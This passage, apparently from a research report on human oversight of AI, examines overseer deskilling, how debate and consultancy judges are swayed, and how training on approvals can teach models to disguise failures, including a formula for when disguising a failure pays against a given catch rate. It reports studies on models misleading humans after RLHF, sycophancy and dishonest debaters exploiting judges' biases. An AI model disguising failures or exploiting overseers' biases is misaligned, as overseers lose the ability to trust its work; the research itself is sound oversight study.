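If a successful manipulation and a lost good decision are equally harmful, the warden is worth having only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. If only 1% are, a successful manipulation would have to be about 24 times as harmful as a lost good decision for the warden to be worthwhile. That could easily be true when an agent is seeking access to sensitive systems. Some of the lost decisions were also harmless. In the file-access task, people who became wary of an honest agent usually offered it specific files instead of refusing, which many employers would prefer.

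A warden of this kind checks for manipulation within one conversation. It would detect little if, over several months, an overseer came to favour a helpful, agreeable model that had no hidden goal.

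## Do overseers lose the skill to judge the work?

An overseer who is alert, impartial and suspicious of a model can still approve its mistakes if they don't know enough to recognise them. If people gradually lose that knowledge by working with a model, rest breaks and warnings won't restore it.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic version of this worry. Engineers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail. But operators who only watch get no practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and in few steps, but after a long period of watching may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Operators also take over when something has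 gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge as well as manual skill. Bainbridge argues that people acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, and recall it easily only if they use it often. The operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

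Bainbridge also noticed a problem that practice doesn't solve. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, it is unclear how a human can check them: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Scalable oversight aims to help humans check such decisions.

The paper argues from examples and earlier research, and it describes two losses: an experienced person's skill can decay, or a newcomer may never acquire the skill. The evidence so far is better for the second.

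### Experienced doctors and pilots

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A trial switched the system on or off at random by date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

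The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

But Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. The five female doctors account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest,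 which could partly be chance.

The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before the system was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. If the second is even partly right, the six-point fall overstates the loss of skill.

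Later studies haven't found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before that period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The odds of a detection afterwards were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before, which rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish one (0.69). However, the Polish study counted adenomas rather than polyps above a certain size.

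Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is removed. If so, it is more like a habit of waiting for the AI than a lost skill. But AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors even when it was on, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI did not decline at a Japanese centre that used AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, though ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

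*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called that study hypothesis-generating. They also cited research by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that heavy automation has diminished airline pilots' manual skills. That fits Bainbridge's argument, but flying by hand is very different from reading code. An overseer's work is closer to a pilot's cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of a flight and working out which instrument is wrong.

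### Programmers who never learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers, most of them junior engineers, learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. They did two coding tasks and then took a quiz. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, those with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, and did especially badly on debugging. The AI users didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

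Scores differed greatly depending on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code (by more than 0.8 standard deviations).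 When the agent users then had to extend the page without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot users, despite starting from better code.

Students answered the questions without their full code in front of them, and half the questions tested whether they remembered what was in it, which a reviewer can usually look up. The agent users also did worse at explaining what a snippet was for, but not clearly worse at predicting what would happen if it changed, which may be closer to what a reviewer does.

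*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask for AI help only in the middle phase. Those who asked did worse in the final phase, when they had to work alone. Making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people catch up later.

### Supervising code that no one has read

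People who supervise models at AI companies are increasingly responsible for work they didn't do. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. "Leading" means it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result.

One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that colleagues were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models, and admitted that he barely looked at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have a second model read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

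These are a few remarks quoted in a paper that argues for more oversight, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they do come from people close to the overseers. In a broader survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of software practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge of using AI, and the same share named reduced understanding of the generated code.

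### Why lost skill looks like capture

An overseer who can't judge a model's work must take its word, ask another model or refuse the work. Signal detection theory shows why they may end up approving more, even if they trust the model no more than before. A reviewer should object when an impression of wrongness is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty command as from a sound one, where

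β = (share of sound commands ÷ share of faulty ones) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With the two bell curves described earlier, this puts the best criterion at

d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Suppose that 1% of commands are faulty and missing one is 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Then β is about 5. The table shows what a sensible reviewer would do at three levels of skill.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Commands approved |
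|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 58% | 3.6% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 2.10 | 14% | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.2% | 0.03% | Almost 100% |

When a reviewer is bad at telling faulty commands from sound ones, most of their objections are false alarms, so it makes sense to object less. In an approval log, this would look the same as growing trust in the model. If a miss were more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula would instead imply that an unskilled reviewer should reject nearly everything, which few employers would tolerate for long.

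A lasting loss of this skill could count as capture, since it comes from handing work to the model and not from evidence about the model. A newcomer who never had the skill hasn't lost it and so hasn't been captured, but a team that gradually fills up with such newcomers becomes just as dependent on the model. Their employer might not notice. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, Yao (2026) argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while only one of them is learning. Telling them apart may require a test without AI.

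### Does judging need the same skills as doing?

Overseers may not need the skills they are losing. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people sensibly redirect their attention. A doctor might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Similarly, a programmer might forget a programming language's syntax and still recognise a bad design.

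Supervising AI might even build judgement. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Some described learning new skills with AI while writing down the standards it should follow. But 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, where they would be least able to check the result. The survey also relied on self-reports.

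The experiments suggest that skill at doing the work helps people judge it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, whichever tool they used. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, better programmers resolved more silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. But these comparisons are between different people, so they don't prove that a good programmer who stops writing code becomes a worse reviewer.

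If Bainbridge is right that people learn by acting and seeing the result, reviewing will teach overseers little unless they find out which of their approvals were mistakes. The model's explanations are a poor substitute for that feedback. In interviews for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 19 of 20 practitioners said they build their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, but 15 of them did so by asking AI. Although that can be a good way to learn, an overseer who believes a wrong explanation may be unable to catch the resulting error in the model's work.

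### Regular work without AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't practical. Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee agents to regularly do the underlying task without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that employers should require such practice, as airlines do by having pilots fly without the autopilot. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with AI separately from performance without it.

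After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it, and an occasional day without AI probably wouldn't either. If they didn't lose skill, experienced people may have less need to practice without AI. The case for such practice is stronger for newcomers, since Shen and Tamkin's participants learned more without AI.

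What people practise also matters. Someone who reviews an agent's code probably gains more from tracking down unfamiliar faults than from writing routine functions by hand. Bainbridge notes that no simulator can reproduce unforeseen faults, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed responses.

### Auditing whether staff understand the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, proposes testing overseers' understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people would then explain it at short notice in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

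At least one person would have to show a thorough understanding of each important aspect of the design, the code and the process. Nobody would have to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the field understands. The auditors would look for evidence that people had understood the work when they approved it, and hadn't just crammed for the meeting. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until its staff had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, but individuals wouldn't face discipline.

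The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If staff would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, 17 audits would have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Auditors could improve these odds by choosing work that looks poorly reviewed.

The audits would reveal some dependence that an approval log doesn't show, and staff who expect to be questioned might read more carefully. But someone who can explain how a system works may still fail to notice a fault in it. Someone could also pass after learning about the work only from the model that wrote it, unless the auditors had checked the model's account against the code themselves.

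## Do methods for supervising stronger models survive these weaknesses?

Scalable oversight methods may let people supervise a model even when they lack the skill to judge its work unaided. But these methods depend on people's judgments, which inattention, misplaced trust or loyalty could distort. Most experiments on people have used paid online participants for a few hours at most.

### What the judge does in each method

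In assisted rating, a person rates a piece of work with a model's help. The person might judge whether a sentence is true or an agent's plan is safe, and the model might supply search results, a critique, several possible answers or its own verdict. If the rater copies the model's verdict, the rating adds nothing to what the developer already had. A rater who has grown fond of the model may read everything carefully and still settle doubtful points in its favour.

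In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer while the judge asks it questions and decides whether to accept that answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the model could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't, so the judge depended on the model's arguments. A deferential judge accepts whatever the model argues for. If the researchers make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, this judge is right 50% of the time. If the model chooses its own answer, as in open consultancy, the judge is right exactly as often as the model, which can look impressive even though the judge has contributed nothing.

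In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and each can attack the other's claims. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. In interactive versions, the judge can also ask questions between rounds. The judge can't defer to both models, but may still favour the answer they believed beforehand, the side that writes more impressively, or the side they know the supervised model supports. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that a judge would ideally start with no view and not know which side the model favours. Few overseers are in that position, because they have usually seen the model's output and expect it to be good.

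### When people expect the model to be right

Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help on judges who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each participant's four.

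The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but someone who accepted all of the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. On the one question that the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. Twenty of them may just have deferred to the model, which supported the right answer during their conversations. Another 40 got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Some people can therefore catch a model's mistakes on a subject they don't know.

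Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. This made them more cautious. On average, someone who began undecided would have become about 74% confident in the model's answer if they had read both arguments, compared with 83% if they had not. Participants who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall, reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy (73% compared with 69%), and participants' stated probabilities were somewhat further from the truth.

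An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who talked with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants' own knowledge probably explained part of this success. People could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the overseer knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

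### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

More recent experiments have used tasks closer to an overseer's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included conversations in which a model might be lying, plans that might be unsafe for a robot to carry out, and records of agents that might be sabotaging their task. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the committee's verdict.

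Some committees worked without help. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order, each with a short rationale. In another condition, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and suggested answers where its confidence was high. People could edit those answers.

Committees without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, but with Sonnet's suggestions they were right on only 20.6%. Gemini's method similarly reduced their accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. These drops were not visible in overall accuracy, because committees also became more accurate on items that the models got right. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's method.

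Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of items. The table shows what these rates imply for 1,000 items.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right where Sonnet is wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Committee right where Sonnet is right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Committee right overall | 625 | 617 |

The suggestions led to 56 fewer corrections of the model's errors and 48 fewer mistakes on items that the model had right. That is a small net loss only if both kinds of mistake are about equally bad. Gemini's method led to about 53 fewer corrections and about 73 fewer mistakes on items that the model had right, so it would be worth using only if missing an error were less than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly overruling the model.

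Committees also recognised fewer of the unsafe robot plans when they had help. They recognised 89.7% without it, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's method. However, the researchers call these comparisons observational because they ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted conditions, so a few unusually careful people could have raised the unassisted score.

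People didn't know which of the three answers Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just copying its verdict. In a lie-detection task, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. Perhaps the model wrote its most convincing rationale for the answer it preferred, or perhaps the same features of the conversation misled both people and the model.

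### Verdicts and evidence

How much people defer seems to depend on how much of the model's conclusion they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a web-searching model check whether sentences written by Gemini were true. The model judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the model was right on 60.5%, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%.

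The researchers then had ten separate groups of about 72 people each rate difficult sentences. One group worked without help, and the others each saw different parts of the model's output. The table compares some of these assisted groups with the unassisted group on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
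| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the model got right, the highest figure for any group. But they did much worse than unassisted people when the model was wrong, so they were not significantly more accurate overall. Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

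Raters who saw this evidence were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the model got right, up from 71.3%, and on 64.0% of those it got wrong, up from 61.5%. If we count disagreeing with the model as an objection, d′ rose from about 0.85 to about 1.18, so these raters were better at telling the model's errors from its correct verdicts, even though they never saw the verdicts. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be useful when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who don't see a verdict also have to draw their own conclusion, while those who see a finished argument can skip that step and just check whether the argument sounds right.

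Looking at evidence doesn't always make people more sceptical. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. Some also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They knew that the model was usually right, and people who expect an answer to be right may find support for it in whatever they read. This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' result, because Jain and colleagues compared forms of help and didn't measure how confidence changed during research. But the rise in confidence suggests that hiding the model's verdict won't help an overseer much if they already assume that the work is sound.

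### Does an opponent protect the judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules. Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the claims, before choosing again.

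Among the 92 people who read a debate on the claims they had been asked about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, who heard from only one persuasive model, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than among the debate judges (58 to 68).

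The debate result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, but with so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Debate seemed to help people who began with a false belief about the general subject. Of 45 such people, 9 chose the right claim before the debate and 20 did afterwards, although this change was not statistically significant on its own. A captured overseer would also start with a false general belief, such as that the model would never sabotage its task. But more than half of these participants still ended up wrong, and an overseer who had had good experiences with a model for months would presumably hold their belief more firmly than someone who had never thought about mirror-image molecules before the study.

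The structure of debate also helps protect against an overseer's loyalty to a model. If both debaters are copies of that model, loyalty gives the overseer no reason to favour either side, unless the overseer knows which answer the model would have given on its own. This protection is weaker when one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, because a loyal overseer can side with the proposer.

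*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that version on coding and logic problems, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, debate lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether it was right or wrong.

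In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. These judges also did much less checking once a critic took part. Human overseers might do the same, assuming that the critic has checked for them.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique gave almost all of the benefit. If that holds for human overseers, they could read one critique instead of a long exchange and would tire less. Longer debates may still help the weakest judges, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal partly made up for using a weaker model as the judge.

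People can also respond to two opposing arguments by ignoring both. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters arguments for both verdicts didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help them when the model was right. These raters had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, which may have put them off. The model also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

A debate opponent may offer little protection if the judge favours a certain style of argument regardless of who is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to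 14.2). About 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used them, and these judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%).

The experiment may overstate the danger. The researchers changed only one side's speeches, so the opponent couldn't point out the jargon or the faulty logic, which is how debate is supposed to protect the judge. They also kept only the altered debates that had swayed at least one model judge. But nobody tailored the tactics to individual judges, and training debaters on people's verdicts might produce more effective tactics.

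Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But they used the same order in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which that side spoke second may just have been harder than the other two. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, despite a small bonus for naming the culprit.

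How well debate resists capture depends on which biases the overseer has developed. It should work fairly well against a preference for one model, provided that the overseer can't tell which side that model supports. It offers less protection if the overseer has come to believe that the model is safe or has got used to the way models argue, because a debater can exploit those biases even with an opponent present.

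### Juries and shared mistakes

According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Using a diverse jury instead of one judge might reduce this risk, but only if the jurors make different mistakes.

Suppose that each judge is right 60% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, a majority of seven judges will be right about 71% of the time. If instead all the judges are right on the same 60% of questions and wrong on the rest, a jury of any size will be right 60% of the time. A dishonest debater who can steer the argument towards questions the judges get wrong will then win every time, even though their average accuracy across all questions looks respectable.

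Model juries seem to have this problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best ones shared most of their mistakes. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Human juries did a little better in Carro and colleagues' data. The researchers put people who had judged the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. Across the same experiments, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. When groups discussed the debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

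Discussion can even spread mistakes. In panels of seven copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Accuracy fell slightly during discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop may be due to chance. In panels that mixed several models, minority judges were more likely to abandon wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

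An AI company's overseers may share even more mistakes than a group of online participants, because they use the same models and hear the same accounts of how reliable those models are. If their judgments have all drifted the same way, a larger jury will mostly repeat the same error.

### Why keep people involved?

People and models still make fairly different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of unassisted human committees had a correlation of 0.41 with those of a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they fall on exactly the same items. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of items, while Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%.

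In practice, it is hard to know whether to believe the human or the model. In 260 set-ups, Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the human's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate source.

Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking. They let the model judge the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the evidence. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. This worked because the model was usually more accurate when it was more confident, and because people did better than the model on the sentences they received. If people come to make the same mistakes as the model, sending them the difficult cases will achieve very little.

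### From one session to many months

Carro's and Liu's participants judged one debate each, and Recchia's participants spent about half an hour on their four main questions. Deference that appears so quickly can't be the result of long contact, and it may disappear when the help stops. Over months, it could get worse as overseers get used to agreeing, or fade as they learn where the model fails.

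Jain and colleagues provide a little evidence about the effects of practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working without help were right about 82.7% of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence together now significantly reduced it. Practice had apparently made people better at the job without protecting them from a misleading verdict. This doesn't necessarily mean they had become more deferential, because following a model that is often wrong lowers a skilled rater's accuracy more than a less skilled rater's.

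An employer could test for growing deference by having the same overseers judge new items with known answers every few months, without help, and comparing their mistakes with the model's. Overseers who are learning should catch more of the model's errors, while those being captured should agree with the model more often on every kind of item and so catch fewer of its errors, even if their overall accuracy improves.

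## Can careless approvals train a model to exploit its overseers?

Approving bad work does harm when the work goes ahead, and it can do more harm if a developer then trains a model on the approval, because similar work becomes more likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a loop. Tired overseers approve plans because they read fluently, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The next model's work is then even easier to approve without thinking.

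Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and the evidence is much better for some of its links than for others.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Long contact makes overseers approve more faulty work | Partly measured, mostly in programmers and volunteers |
| Developers train models on people's approvals | Documented |
| Training on approvals makes faulty work more convincing | Measured, but the size of the effect is disputed |
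| More convincing work makes overseers even less careful | Conjecture |

Without the last link, careless approvals would still make models worse, but the damage wouldn't compound. None of the studies below followed the same overseers and model through the whole loop.

### Why disguising a failure pays

Suppose that a model fails on a share q of its tasks, and can either admit each failure or pass it off as a success. Overseers approve every real success, reject every admitted failure, and catch a disguised failure with probability d. A model that admits its failures earns approval on 1 − q of its tasks. A model that disguises them earns approval on

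(1 − q) + q(1 − d)

of its tasks, so it gains q(1 − d) from the disguise.

If q is 20%, the honest model earns 80% approval. A model that disguises its failures earns 88% if overseers catch 60% of them, and 96% if they catch only 20%. The gain from disguise doubles from 8 points to 16 when the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, as it did in the earlier example of an overseer whose trust drifts over 1,000 outputs.

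Disguising failures also makes a model look more reliable. If overseers catch 20% of disguised failures, they would find failures in only 4% of the disguising model's tasks, compared with 20% of the honest model's, and would probably check it less. This is a good argument for the last step in the loop, but nobody has measured whether overseers actually check less.

By this formula, disguise gains something whenever d is below 1, so even careful overseers encourage it a little. That is because a disguised failure costs the model no more than an admitted one when overseers catch it. Suppose the developer instead subtracts k approvals' worth of reward for each disguise that overseers catch. Disguise then pays only if

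1 − d > kd

If overseers catch 60% of disguised failures, a penalty k above about 0.7 removes the incentive to disguise them. If they catch 20%, k must exceed 4. If they catch 5%, roughly the hit rate late in Anthropic's permission-prompt sessions, k must exceed 19. A penalty that large would be risky because it would also apply to sound work whenever an overseer raised a false alarm.

An incentive does nothing until the model sometimes behaves in the way it rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for how a trait spreads. For a trait that can be read off the output, the change in its average level after a training step is

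ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait, ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability, and Cov is the covariance between them. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes natural selection. It means that a trait can spread because highly rewarded outputs happen to share it, even if nobody meant to reward it. So Mitchell and colleagues are right that developers needn't aim for work that is easy to skim in order to get it.

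The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a related rule: with each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its frequency times its average reward advantage. With the same advantage, a disguise that appears in 1% of attempts would at first gain weight a tenth as fast as one that appears in 10%. If a model almost never disguises its failures, careless approvals therefore have little to reinforce.

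### What training on approval has done

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains models on its users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company uses data on which suggestions people accept or reject to improve a model that handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. If many users became careless, this could affect the model within a day, although Cursor tests each version before releasing it.

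*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's wrong work more convincing. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The graders were automated stand-ins for human judgement. People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, with three minutes for an answer about a long text and ten for a program.

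Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% and from 53% to 30%. In the programming task, it fell from 70% to 52%. People spent at least as long checking the trained models' work, so they hadn't stopped trying.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading task. The automated grader never saw the text that the questions were about, and the model saw too little of it to answer about 87% of the questions. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to make its answers convincing.

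When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text in one version of the task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

Wen and colleagues reply in a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the text from the grader because people with limited time can't check long references either. If so, their experiment is weak evidence about training with well-informed graders and more relevant to overseers who lack the time or skill to judge the work. The newer model's results suggest that even with such overseers, the effect may depend on the details.

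The best-known case outside the laboratory involves ordinary users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

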